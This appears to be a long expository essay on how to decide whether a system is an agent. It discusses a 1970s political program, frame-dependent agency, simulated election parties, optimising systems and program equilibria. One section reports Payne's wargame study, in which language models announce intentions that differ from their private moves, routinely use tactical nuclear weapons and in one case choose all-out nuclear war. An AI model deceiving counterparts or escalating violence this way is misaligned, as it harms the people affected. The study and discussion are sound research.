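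The program together with its goal trees is a much better candidate. It has all three parts that Altair looks for. Its scripts, stored facts and Soviet tree serve as a world model, the American tree represents values, and the strategies do the planning. It should also pass the causal test for the facts in its memory. If someone edited the stored treaty so that the United States kept control of the canal, the damage to American goals would disappear, and so would the reason for voting no. A change to the real treaty would make no difference until somebody entered it, as with the voter file in fixed-model search.

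However, this candidate raises the question of how many agents there are. To predict what Russia will do, POLITICS applies the same strategies to the Russian tree. If the program plus the American tree counts as an agent, so does the program plus the Russian tree, and the two take turns using the same code. A similar problem would arise if one copy of fixed-model search played both parties in the toy election. So "Is the program an agent?" can be the wrong question, because one program may involve more than one agent.

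The program doesn't treat the two countries quite equally, though. In a conservative run, it models Russia as a conservative sees it, and only to help work out what the United States should do. Loading the liberal goal trees replaces that model with a different one.

### Advice that nobody carries out

POLITICS recommends that Congress vote against the treaty, but no part of the program casts a vote. Its next story is whatever the operator types. It therefore fails Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions must affect what it senses later. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, it would also score 0 for the goal of protecting American military strength, because a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect.

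Even if printing an answer counts as an action, POLITICS doesn't choose its answers for their effects. It evaluates a vote by Congress, not the result of telling somebody how Congress should vote. If its readers always did the opposite of what it recommended, an adviser who knew this and wanted the treaty to fail would praise the treaty, but POLITICS would still recommend against it. This is the same weakness that the contrary voters exposed in the table version, so by the causal test POLITICS isn't an agent with respect to the effects of its advice.

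Whether a program's output counts as an action depends on whether anybody or anything outside the program reliably carries it out. Fixed-model search only prints a number, but that number is a platform because the toy election uses it as one. Likewise, a chess program that displays its moves is still playing chess if a person moves the pieces for it.

POLITICS could become a player in this sense with little change. The operator could type in each recommendation as the next event, let the program work out Russia's reply, and type that in too, so that the program's advice would affect what it read next. Carbonell's diagram of the counterplanning process already includes a suitable step, in which X, after blocking Y's plan, watches for Y to try another plan or get around the obstacle. This step has no use in a question-and-answer session about a single news item, because there are no later moves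 to watch for.

### Four conditions and the choice of a frame

So far, the answer has depended on where POLITICS ends and on what counts as its action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this happens with every system. They start from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009, and divide it into four conditions:

- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
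- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its environment.
- It adapts what it does in light of those goals.

A system that fails any of these conditions isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues claim that judging whether a system meets each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

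To illustrate the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can be counted as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The goal tree in POLITICS can likewise be counted as part of the program or as part of its surroundings. To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, where the movement starts outside the wall. For harder cases, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the causal test depends on which variables the modeller lists.

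The condition about goals requires the observer to make a choice because, as with the table of random answers, every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of doing so, unless the observer adds another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether POLITICS adapts also depends on the observer's frame. It adapts in one frame because it gives different advice on different stories, but not in another, because its strategies and goal trees never change and it always gives the same advice on the same story.

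The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Even if judging agency requires a frame, different frames can give the same verdict, just as a car's speed depends on the frame of reference but whether it hits another car doesn't. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues claim only that in some cases two plausible lists of variables lead to opposite verdicts. All plausible frames could still agree on many systems, and they probably agree on the wall. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

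There is a separate objection to Abel and colleagues' case about boundaries. Drawing the boundary of POLITICS around the code alone picks out a different object from drawing it around the code and the goal trees. If only the second object is an agent, there is no conflict between the two frames. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions would depend on a frame anyway.

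Some facts also stay the same in every frame. When the voters turn contrary, polling search moves from 6 to 10 and the table version stays at 6. A modeller can describe this move as a new decision rule or as the old rule responding to new poll replies, but no choice of variables makes the table version move.

The most doubtful part of the argument is Abel and colleagues' description of the choice of frame as "arbitrary". If we say the working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when somebody opens a window in winter. Giving the broken one a goal lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from knowing its setting is stuck. That is a good reason to describe only the working one in terms of goals. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle,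 in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

On that principle, some frames for POLITICS are better than others, but the best one depends on the question. An operator who has just loaded the liberal trees and wants to predict the next answer should draw the boundary around the program and the trees. Prediction is impossible without the trees, and thinking about actual liberals could mislead the operator, since their goals may differ from those in the trees. A political scientist who wants to know how conservatives reason has to compare the depicted policy maker with real conservatives. Abel and colleagues are right that somebody has to choose the question, but once the question is chosen, the choice of frame is no longer arbitrary.

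### A stricter list

Another response to this vagueness is to set stricter criteria, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* does. It requires lasting effects on the environment, planning over several steps, and memory that persists between interactions. These criteria excluded all four versions of the eleven-voter program. POLITICS comes somewhat closer to meeting them. Its strategies can set a subgoal, suspend a plan until conditions improve, and then resume it, so it arguably plans over several steps. It also remembers its interpretation of the treaty through seven questions. But its advice has no lasting effect on anything it advises about. Under the paper's criteria, an agent's goals should also adapt to the environment, but a goal tree doesn't change until somebody replaces it.

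The paper offers this list as practical vocabulary for AI systems and avoids the word "agency" as too philosophically loaded. It instead proposes "agenticness", which systems that meet the minimum have to varying degrees along five dimensions. A stricter list still needs a frame, because somebody has to decide how long an effect must last and whether a memory outside the program counts as the program's own.

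### Language models as heads of government

Memory becomes a practical question when a large language model, a program trained to generate text, plays a government. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

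Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and privately chooses what it will actually do, which may be different. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They see these options as verbal descriptions without numbers. The simulation gives each model a memory of its opponent's behaviour in which older moves fade, except for major betrayals. A model with this memory comes much closer to meeting the stricter list than the model alone.

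In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games without a deadline but won 6 of the 8 that had one.

A country launched an all-out nuclear war three times, and these cases show why the source of an action matters. With a small probability, the simulation replaces a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2's country launched two of the wars, but both times the model had chosen a less aggressive action and an accident changed it to all-out war. Gemini chose the third war itself. A study of how crises end should count all three, but a study of what models are willing to do should count only Gemini's. The 95% figure may also include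 some strikes that no model chose, since Payne's totals count accidents.

The goals that the models pursued came partly from the text Payne gave them. In some scenarios, this text told the leader of a rising power that "this opportunity may not come again". The same reasoning appeared in every such game, but Claude cited the scenario as its source for the phrase, so these games are poor evidence that the models arrived at the idea by themselves. Payne nevertheless treats the pattern as strong support for the theory that rising powers seize their chances.

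The models didn't simply follow the text, however. It described one country's leader as unpredictable, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. Claude did so in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none, though GPT-5.2 must have played that leader at least once, in the game against itself. The models also behaved very differently in the same scenario, a crisis that tests a country's commitment to its allies. Payne scores each option on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war:

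| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and its copy | 125 | 40 |

Each row covers only one game, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the scenario was the same, so the models probably explain some of it too.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2, unlike the other models, aimed to avoid escalation rather than to win. In one game that it lost, it described its objective as recovering territory without starting a nuclear war. Payne hypothesizes that this restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and may reward it for sounding peaceful, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The change in games with deadlines is also hard to explain, because the deadlines came with different stories and Payne can't fully separate their effects.

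The simulation had rules for deciding who won, but Payne notes that its code never made a country's ultimate aim explicit. He assumed the aim would be security, perhaps with power or territory as a stand-in. When GPT-5.2 lost games without a deadline, it failed if its goal was to win, but at least partly succeeded if its goal was to avoid nuclear war. Its written reasons suggest the goal was to avoid nuclear war, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choices.

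With POLITICS, anyone can change one entry in the goal tree and see whether the advice changes. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to state the country's ultimate aim in the prompt and change only that line, keeping the model, the scenario and both countries' forces the same. If the choices changed with that line, the prompt would be supplying the goal. If GPT-5.2 showed restraint whatever the stated aim, the restraint would more likely come from the model. Payne's games couldn't include this experiment because their prompts didn't state an ultimate aim.

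## Simulated parties that search, and parties that follow simple rules

Payne had to guess GPT-5.2's goal. Political scientists who simulate elections rarely have to guess, because the code shows that most of their parties are programmed to seek votes. Some parties test several platforms and keep the best one, while others follow a rule of one or two lines without testing any.

### A challenger guided by polls

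In *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*, Kollman, Miller and Page (1992) simulated a series of elections between two parties. The winner keeps its platform for the next election. The loser becomes the challenger and spends the campaign looking for a platform that would beat the incumbent's, using only polls.

Kollman, Miller and Page (1993), in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes*, describe a larger version. A platform takes one of nine positions on each of ten issues, so there are about 3.5 billion platforms. Each of the 2,501 voters has an ideal position on every issue and a strength of 0, 1 or 2, which measures how much the issue matters to them. Voter j's utility from platform y is

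u_j(y) = − Σ_i s_ji (x_ji − y_i)²,

where x_ji is the voter's ideal position on issue i, s_ji is the strength and y_i is the platform's position. Each voter backs the party whose platform gives the higher utility. In the 1992 version a party could poll all the voters, but here each poll reaches only 251 of them, chosen at random, with an error of about 5%.

The challenger uses one of three search methods. A hill-climbing party changes its platform slightly, polls voters on the new version, adopts it if it does better, and repeats. A party using random search generates many platforms close to its current one and adopts whichever polls best. A party using a genetic algorithm starts with a population of platforms similar to its own. Platforms that poll well against the incumbent get more copies, some copies swap runs of positions, a few positions change at random, and the cycle repeats. Kollman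 and colleagues liken these methods, respectively, to a party that fine-tunes its message with focus groups, one that picks the best candidate among volunteers, and one whose factions argue and borrow each other's ideas.

They picture the search as a walk over an "electoral landscape", in which each platform's height is the share of the vote it would win against the incumbent. A hill-climbing party can get stuck on a small peak, even in the eleven-voter example. If the voters are contrary and the rival stands at 7, a hill-climber that starts at 5 moves to 4, which is better, then to 3, and so on down to 0, where it wins 7 votes. It never reaches platform 10, which would win 9, because it would first have to pass through 6, which is worse than 5.

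By the fourth election, the simulated parties' winning platforms were, surprisingly, among the 1% of all platforms closest to what voters wanted overall. The search method made little difference to how close they came. Parties using the genetic algorithm left their starting platforms faster and coped better with landscapes that had many small peaks, but by the tenth election parties using any of the three methods had moved about equally far.

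What voters cared about mattered more. When they cared most about issues where they held moderate views, the landscape was smooth and both parties soon adopted moderate platforms close to each other. When they cared most about issues where they held extreme views, or when how much they cared about an issue was unrelated to how extreme their views on it were, the landscape was more rugged and the parties stayed further apart.

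The challenger won almost every time in the first election, but only about 25% of the time by the tenth. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, with several issues, some platform would nearly always defeat the incumbent's. Most of the losing challengers had therefore failed to find a platform that would have won. Kollman and colleagues explain that the landscape flattens as platforms improve, so a small change gains fewer votes. Polling error makes this worse, because a poll of 251 people can easily show a small gain as a loss.

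### Whether an imperfect search finds a "best" reaction

A challenger that loses three times out of four is not playing the best response. In a typical campaign, a hill-climbing party tests 40 platforms, or about one in every 87 million possible platforms. The one that looks best may do so only because of who happened to answer the poll.

But the challenger does compare options, so it is the opposite of the table version of the eleven-voter program. The phrase "the best reaction" in a simulator's documentation could therefore mean either the best response or the best of the options the program compared.

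One way to tell a party using random search from one using a table is to have a volunteer suggest a platform that would easily beat the incumbent. The party using random search would poll the platform and adopt it, but the party using the table could not consider it. On this view, the challenger's failures come from the short list of platforms it looks at, and it chooses from that list the same way polling search does.

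The challenger has less of a world model than polling search does. Its polls return one number for each platform tested, and it never has to represent where voters stand or why they prefer one platform to another, because the voters evaluate the platforms themselves. Someone who insists that an agent have an internal model would have to count the party and its pollsters together as the agent.

Page (1991), in *Simulations and Spatial Voting Methods*, argues that parties that search imperfectly may never find optimal positions. He concludes that it is more useful to follow the sequence of winning platforms than to look for an equilibrium, a pair of platforms that neither party would want to leave.

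### Winners that stand still

In these simulations a party searches only after it has lost. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005) build a mathematical model around this rule in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*. They take the idea of satisficing from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it to mean accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In the model only winning is good enough, so the winner keeps its platform and the loser looks for another.

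Their main theorem assumes only that the losing party has at least some fixed chance of trying a new platform as long as there are platforms it hasn't tried. The winning platform then ends up, with probability one, in what political scientists call the top cycle, the set of platforms that can be reached from any other platform by a chain of majority victories. If one platform beats all the others, the top cycle contains only that platform.

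The proof sorts platforms into levels so that every platform on a higher level beats every platform on a lower one. The winner keeps its platform, and a challenger with a platform from a lower level loses, so the winning platform never drops to a lower level. A challenger that keeps trying new platforms will eventually find one from a higher level and win.

In the toy election, this works even if the challenger picks its platform at random. It picks 5 once in eleven elections on average. Platform 5 beats every other platform, so once a party has adopted it, it wins every later election. Someone who saw only the winning platforms would see them settle on exactly what the median voter wants, and might conclude that the parties were aiming for it.

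Bendor and colleagues show that the parties' aims can make little difference to where the winning platform ends up. Suppose the challenger nearly always picks the platform that wins the most votes against the incumbent, but occasionally makes a mistake and could pick any platform. The winning platform still ends up in the top cycle. The same is true if one party maximises votes and the other maximises ideological purity, provided both sometimes make such mistakes. In their words, "the selection environment trumps the agent's intentions". Better information speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends.

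It is hard to infer a simulated party's goals from election results because, in the long run, a vote-maximiser, an ideologue that makes mistakes and a lottery can all produce winners from the same set of platforms. Their losing platforms are more informative. With one issue and a challenger that maximises votes, both parties end up at the median voter's position and stay there. In Bendor and colleagues' model, the loser is never satisfied, so it keeps moving away even from a platform it could not improve on. They point out that real parties in two-party systems rarely adopt identical platforms, which counts in favour of their model.

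A satisficing party compares options only some of the time. After a victory it ignores its rival completely, and it searches again only when it loses.

### Laver's rules

Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, gave up the search over untested platforms altogether. Several parties compete on a map with two dimensions, for example left to right on the economy and liberal to conservative on social matters. Voters support the closest party, the parties adjust, the voters choose again, and this goes on forever. Each party follows one of four rules:

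- Sticker never moves.
- Aggregator works out the average position of its current supporters and moves there.
- Hunter checks whether its last step gained votes. If so, it takes another step in the same direction. If not, it turns and takes a step in a new, random direction.
- Predator finds the largest party and takes a step towards it, unless it is the largest party itself.

The details vary between versions. In Laver's *Party competition Ch7*, the code accompanying a 2012 book by Laver and Ernest Sergenti, a Hunter whose last move did not gain support chooses its new direction from the half-circle behind it, and a Predator moves toward the closest party larger than itself.

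An Aggregator moves to the average position of its supporters, regardless of whether this helps it win. In the toy election, an Aggregator that starts at 6 against a rival fixed at 7 has the voters from 0 to 6 as supporters, so it moves to their average, 3. It then loses its rightmost supporters to the rival, which shifts the average left again. It settles at 2 with 5 votes, although 7 were available.

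Aggregator represents people well. A party using it moves to the average position of its supporters, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. If discontent is measured by squared distance, this move never increases the supporters' total discontent. Total discontent also falls when voters then switch to a closer party. If every party is an Aggregator, total discontent can therefore only fall until the parties stop moving, even though no party computes this total or compares two positions to reduce it.

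The 2012 code adds a fifth rule, Explorer, which does compare options. Between elections, Explorer jumps to random positions near its last platform and records how many votes it would get at each. On election day it adopts the best position it found, if that beats its last result. This is essentially random search, but the other parties keep moving during the campaign, so a position that scored well early may be a poor choice by the end.

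The code also includes satisficing versions of Hunter, Predator and Explorer. These stay still while their vote share is above a "comfort threshold" of 6% to 31%, and otherwise follow the ordinary rule. Parties whose support stays too low die, and new ones with randomly chosen rules appear where voters are unhappy. Selection therefore works on the rules, much as voters select platforms in the model of Bendor and colleagues.

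### Which rules win votes

Geyer and Mellacher (2024), in *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions*, repeated Laver's 2005 experiment with 1,000 voters, 2 to 16 parties, and 620 different mixes of the four rules. They ran each setting 100 times, for 500 rounds each time. When voters' views never changed, they got the same ranking as Laver. Hunter and Aggregator were almost tied for first in both how often they won and their average vote share, and Sticker and Predator were far behind.

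They then let voters change their minds. In each round, a voter's position x becomes

(1 − α − β)x + αm + βp,

where m is the average position of the other voters within a certain range and p is the position of the party the voter supports. The number α sets how much voters influence each other, and β sets how strongly a party attracts its supporters to its own views. The ranking changed considerably:

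| Electorate | α | β | Which rules did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed views | 0 | 0 | Hunter and Aggregator nearly tied, then Sticker and Predator far behind |
| Voters influence each other over a wide range | 0.1 | 0 | Aggregator and Predator equal, ahead of Hunter and Sticker |
| Parties attract their supporters | 0 | 0.1 | Predator won most often, then Aggregator, Sticker and Hunter |

In the second case, voters gather at a single point. Hunter has to find that point by chance, because most steps don't change its vote and so don't show it where to go. Aggregator and Predator reach it easily. In the third case, Predator takes its supporters along when it moves towards a larger party, so it no longer loses the votes it started with by imitating. However, the average vote shares of Predator, Aggregator and Sticker were very close. Sticker may also have benefited from the random starting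 positions, which spread voters and parties evenly over the map.

Predator was less successful when Geyer and Mellacher added random changes to voters' opinions. Aggregator then did best in nearly every setting, and Hunter recovered somewhat. In their summary for a later conference, they still describe Aggregator as the usual winner, with Predator ahead only when party attraction is strong.

Predator's results also depend on how its step size is programmed. In Laver's original version, a Predator that was not the largest party always took a full step, even if that carried it past its target. Laver and Sergenti called the result "pathological" because several Predators would converge on the same point and then keep jumping over it, leaving one of them as the winner. Geyer and Mellacher let Predator take a shorter step when it is close to its target. *A Baseline ABM of Party Competition*, a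 chapter of the 2012 book, leaves Predator out of its basic model and keeps the other three.

*Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* (Lehrer and Schumacher, 2018) changed what simulated parties compete for. The parties form coalitions after each election and care about government policy, cabinet seats, or both. Parties that follow a new rule, Governator, move towards the position of the outgoing government. Aggregator performed best on the main measure, how well governments represent voters, as it had in Laver and Sergenti's work on representation in parliament.

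In the coalition stage, each party works out how much it would gain from every possible government (31 of them if there are five parties) and ranks them. A non-partisan head of state combines the rankings and proposes a government, and each party accepts the proposal if it is better than keeping the old government. A Governator party therefore compares 31 options when it ranks coalitions but none when it picks its platform, so whether it compares options has to be asked separately for each decision.

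### Predator and Hunter

These rankings don't show which rules respond to the effects of their own moves. In one electorate, Predator won most often even though it never checks whether a step gained or lost it votes, while Hunter, which checks after every step, came last.

| Rule | Information it uses | Compares options | Changes course if a step loses votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | none | no | no |
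| Aggregator | its supporters' positions | no | no |
| Predator | party sizes and the target's position | no | no |
| Hunter | its own votes now and one step ago | no | yes |
| Explorer | its own votes at several positions | yes | yes |

Only Predator fits the usual description of a simulator that reacts to a rival's policy. Suppose voters started deserting any party whose policy came too close to the largest party's. Predator would keep approaching the largest party and keep losing votes. Hunter would turn away after losing votes, even though its rule doesn't mention any other party.

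Hunter does compare its present position with its previous one, but it has already tried both and isn't choosing between them. After a bad step it doesn't go back to the better position, and it never estimates where its next step will lead. Lehrer and Schumacher call Hunter a hill-climbing algorithm, which is a fair description of its path. But the hill-climbing party of Kollman and colleagues polls voters on a new platform before adopting it, and stays where it is if the poll is bad, whereas Hunter has to move to a new position to find out how it performs.

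This makes Hunter clumsy. On the toy election's scale it can only turn around, so with a rival fixed at 7 it ends up alternating between 5 and 7 and wins 6.5 votes on average, half a vote less than the best response. If the voters then turn contrary, it takes one or two steps the wrong way, turns around, and walks to one end of the scale within seven steps. It finishes near 0 with about 7 votes or near 10 with about 9, depending on where it was when the voters changed. Polling search moves to 10 at once, but only because it polls voters on platforms it hasn't tried.

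Hunter also can't distinguish the effect of its own move from the effect of a rival's. Suppose Hunter moves from 4 to 5 while its rival moves from 7 to 6, and Hunter's vote stays at 6. Because its vote hasn't risen, Hunter turns back to 4, even though 5 was the best response to the rival's new platform, and its vote drops to 5.5.

### What Hunter's decision rule is

Whether Hunter passes the causal test depends on what we call its decision rule. We could call the whole procedure the rule: it takes the current vote, the previous vote and the current direction, and returns the next step. Under that definition Hunter fails, because contrary voters don't change the procedure. Polling search fails for the same reason when a modeller lists the poll replies among its inputs.

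The other candidate is the direction in which Hunter is currently moving. The votes are then part of the process that sets it, and contrary voters do change it. Everitt suggests that whatever persists between rounds is a mechanism, which supports this choice because Hunter keeps its direction as long as its votes rise. But near a peak Hunter turns around every second step, so its direction hardly persists. A more natural choice is where Hunter settles, which is what Ånestrand looks at in learning systems. Hunter settles between 5 and 7 with ordinary voters and at one end of the scale with contrary ones.

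Kenton and colleagues' proofs don't cover a system like this, since they assume that an agent plays a best response after every change. A Hunter that settles near 0 when it could have won more votes at 10 has adapted, but only to the nearest peak in votes, which isn't its best response.

Choosing the current direction as the decision rule also has a drawback, because Predator's direction changes too. If voters make a different party the largest, Predator turns to follow it. A change of direction is therefore not enough to pass the test, and the tester has to find out what the change depends on. The case of voters who punish imitation shows that Predator's direction doesn't depend on how its own steps affect its votes.

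### Goals as feedback

Hunter fits an older idea of what it means to have a goal. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication that developed in the 1940s, thought of goal pursuit as feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the gap. A system can do this without foreseeing anything or considering alternatives, as the standard example, a thermostat, does.

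By this standard, Predator also has a goal. Its target is the largest party's position, and every step brings it closer. If someone moves it to the other side of the map, it starts back. The satisficing Hunter is even more like a thermostat, since it switches on when its vote falls below the threshold and off when the vote recovers.

The ordinary Hunter is different because it has no target to measure its distance from. Its rule uses only whether the last step gained votes, not how many votes the party could win. This lets it cope with the kind of reversal that made the thermostat fail when its heater cooled the room. Suppose a party's press office reverses every announcement, so that a step to the left moves the party to the right. Predator would move further and further from its target. Hunter would still continue or turn depending on whether its last step gained votes, because its rule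 doesn't depend on any particular direction being the right one.

How much information this kind of feedback provides depends on the surroundings. When Geyer and Mellacher's voters gathered at one point, Hunter's code had not changed, but the votes no longer indicated which direction to move. A party that polled voters about their positions would have found them immediately.

### Optimising systems

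Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system in terms of this dependence on surroundings. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it will still reach the right answer, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong result after such a change. A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, though a weak one, because a barrier can stop it from reaching the bottom. If there is also a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system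 can get past the barrier.

A Hunter, a rival fixed at 7 and eleven ordinary voters together form an optimising system in this sense. Wherever we put Hunter on the scale, it returns to the area between 5 and 7. If we overwrite its memory of its previous vote, it takes at most one wrong turn before recovering. Sticker fails this test because it stays wherever we put it. The table version passes if we move its platform between elections, because it looks up 6 again next time, but it fails if we change how voters behave. This shows why Flint judges robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive.

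In some models of elections, the parties are guaranteed to reach the target. *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting* (Miller and Stadler, 1994) analyses two parties that keep adjusting their platforms in whichever direction gains votes, while voters choose partly at random. The parties converge on the same stable point whatever platforms they start with. Mathematicians call such a point an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that they already study optimising systems as systems with attractors.

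That makes the definition very broad. *Defining optimization*, which presents the search for a formal definition as an open problem in agent foundations, accepts that systems with attractors are optimisers but regards agents as the more interesting class. It also gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water within a small space although nobody would call it an optimiser. Flint likewise treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. A tree is an optimising system because it grows towards a mature form and recovers from damage, but it is not a goal-directed agent because it has no part that optimises a separate part.

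Duality is Flint's term for how far one can make this separation. A robot that moves a vase has high duality. A related property, retargetability, is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, whereas giving a tree different leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

Hunter is closer to the robot on both counts. A programmer can point to its code, and reversing one comparison in that code would make it avoid votes. But the code doesn't contain the target. The voters and the rival determine where Hunter ends up, and it needs their response at every step to get there. We have to draw the boundary around the voters as well as the code to get a system that finds popular platforms, because the code alone just turns when a number fails to rise.

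The parties that choose by lottery are more like the tree. Together with the voters and the rule that winners stay put, they reliably bring the winning platform to 5, and return it there if somebody moves the incumbent to 9. But neither party does the optimising. If we copied one of them into a simulation where nobody votes, it would pick platforms at random, whereas Hunter would start looking for donors if we copied it into a simulation where parties compete for donations and connected its input to the donations.

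## Programs that respond to the rival's decision rule

None of the simulated parties uses a rival's rule for choosing its next platform, and RAND's Red relied on a description of Blue that people had written beforehand. A program that can read its rival's code has access to the rival's whole decision rule, including what the rival would do in situations that never come up.

Game theorists study this possibility in program games. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others' text before it outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

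His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if both reason this way, they get 1 each. A plain promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would still gain by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation here, but two conditional commitments can.

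Tennenholtz describes a program that cooperates if the rival's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. He also proves more generally that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to.

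This program is fragile because it compares texts. If one programmer types an extra space, the two programs defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore looked for a program that responds to what the rival does, regardless of how the rival's code is written.

### Two programs that simulate each other

A program can try to find out what a rival will do by running the rival's code, but if both programs do this before choosing an action, neither ever outputs one. Program A runs program B, which runs A, which runs B again, and so on. The chain has no last step, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

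Tennenholtz avoids the problem of programs that never finish by comparing texts and using a language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a default, such as defection, when a program doesn't finish. In practice, a referee would need a time limit. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) recalls a tournament whose rules disqualified any program that ran too long.

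Oesterheld's program works without a referee. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its rival. Otherwise, it simulates the rival and copies the simulated move. If ε is 0.1 and two such programs meet, they form a chain of simulations with an average length of ten. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so the program at the top cooperates too. A program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program one time in ten, but its average payoff is 1.4, compared with 3 if it cooperated.

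With three players, each program has to run two others, so every run starts 1.8 new ones on average and the simulations may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many levels of simulation remain, and passes a shortened list to the programs it runs. The programs can then reach any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could force them down to. Without a shared list, simulation can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

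### A crisis between two governments

Predicting a rival perfectly can also be a disadvantage. Suppose two governments choose at the same time whether to back down or escalate. The first number in each cell is our government's payoff, and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival backs down | Rival escalates |
|---|---|---|
| We back down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We escalate | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. A player does best by escalating if its rival backs down and backing down if its rival escalates.

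Our government submits a program that reads the rival's code, predicts its action and plays the best response. The rival submits a program with one instruction, "escalate". Our program predicts this and backs down, because escalating too would bring 0. It gets 1 and the rival gets 4. If the two governments had swapped programs, ours would have got the 4.

The one-line program isn't better in general, because two of them get 0 each. The payoff for two best-responders depends on how they handle simulating each other. If each backs down when its simulation runs out of time, they get 3 each. A government choosing between the two programs then faces the same table as before, with "submit the best-responder" in place of "back down", so letting programs read each other's code has moved the crisis from choosing an action to choosing a program.

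A best-responder could seem less of an agent because its rival can easily steer it. The rival can make it escalate or back down by doing the opposite. Autonomy is one of the seven capacities on Chai and Railton's list, and a program whose moves depend so heavily on its rival seems to have little of it.

However, the rival steers the best-responder only by changing what the best-responder's actions would achieve, and the causal test checks for sensitivity to such changes. If the payoff from mutual escalation were 2 instead of 0, the best-responder would answer escalation with escalation. The rival cannot steer the one-line program, but that is not evidence of agency, since the same is true of a rock. The best-responder also compares options, so it is the better candidate for an agent under the deliberative definition as well. The problem with how it chooses is that it takes the rival's program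 as given, although the rival's programmer may have picked that program because a best-responder would give way to it.

### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always plays its best response always defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted a program that did better without becoming exploitable. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the rival will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a rival that defects.

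It isn't obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □S for "there is a proof of S". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □S → S, they also prove S itself. The argument then has three steps:

1. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate with itself if there is a proof of S, so anyone who reads the code can prove □S → S.
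2. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.
3. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The first step follows from FairBot's code, which makes □S → S true for this statement. The axioms can't prove in general that whatever has a proof is true, though we normally assume it. Löb's theorem implies that they can prove □S → S only for statements S that they can also prove.

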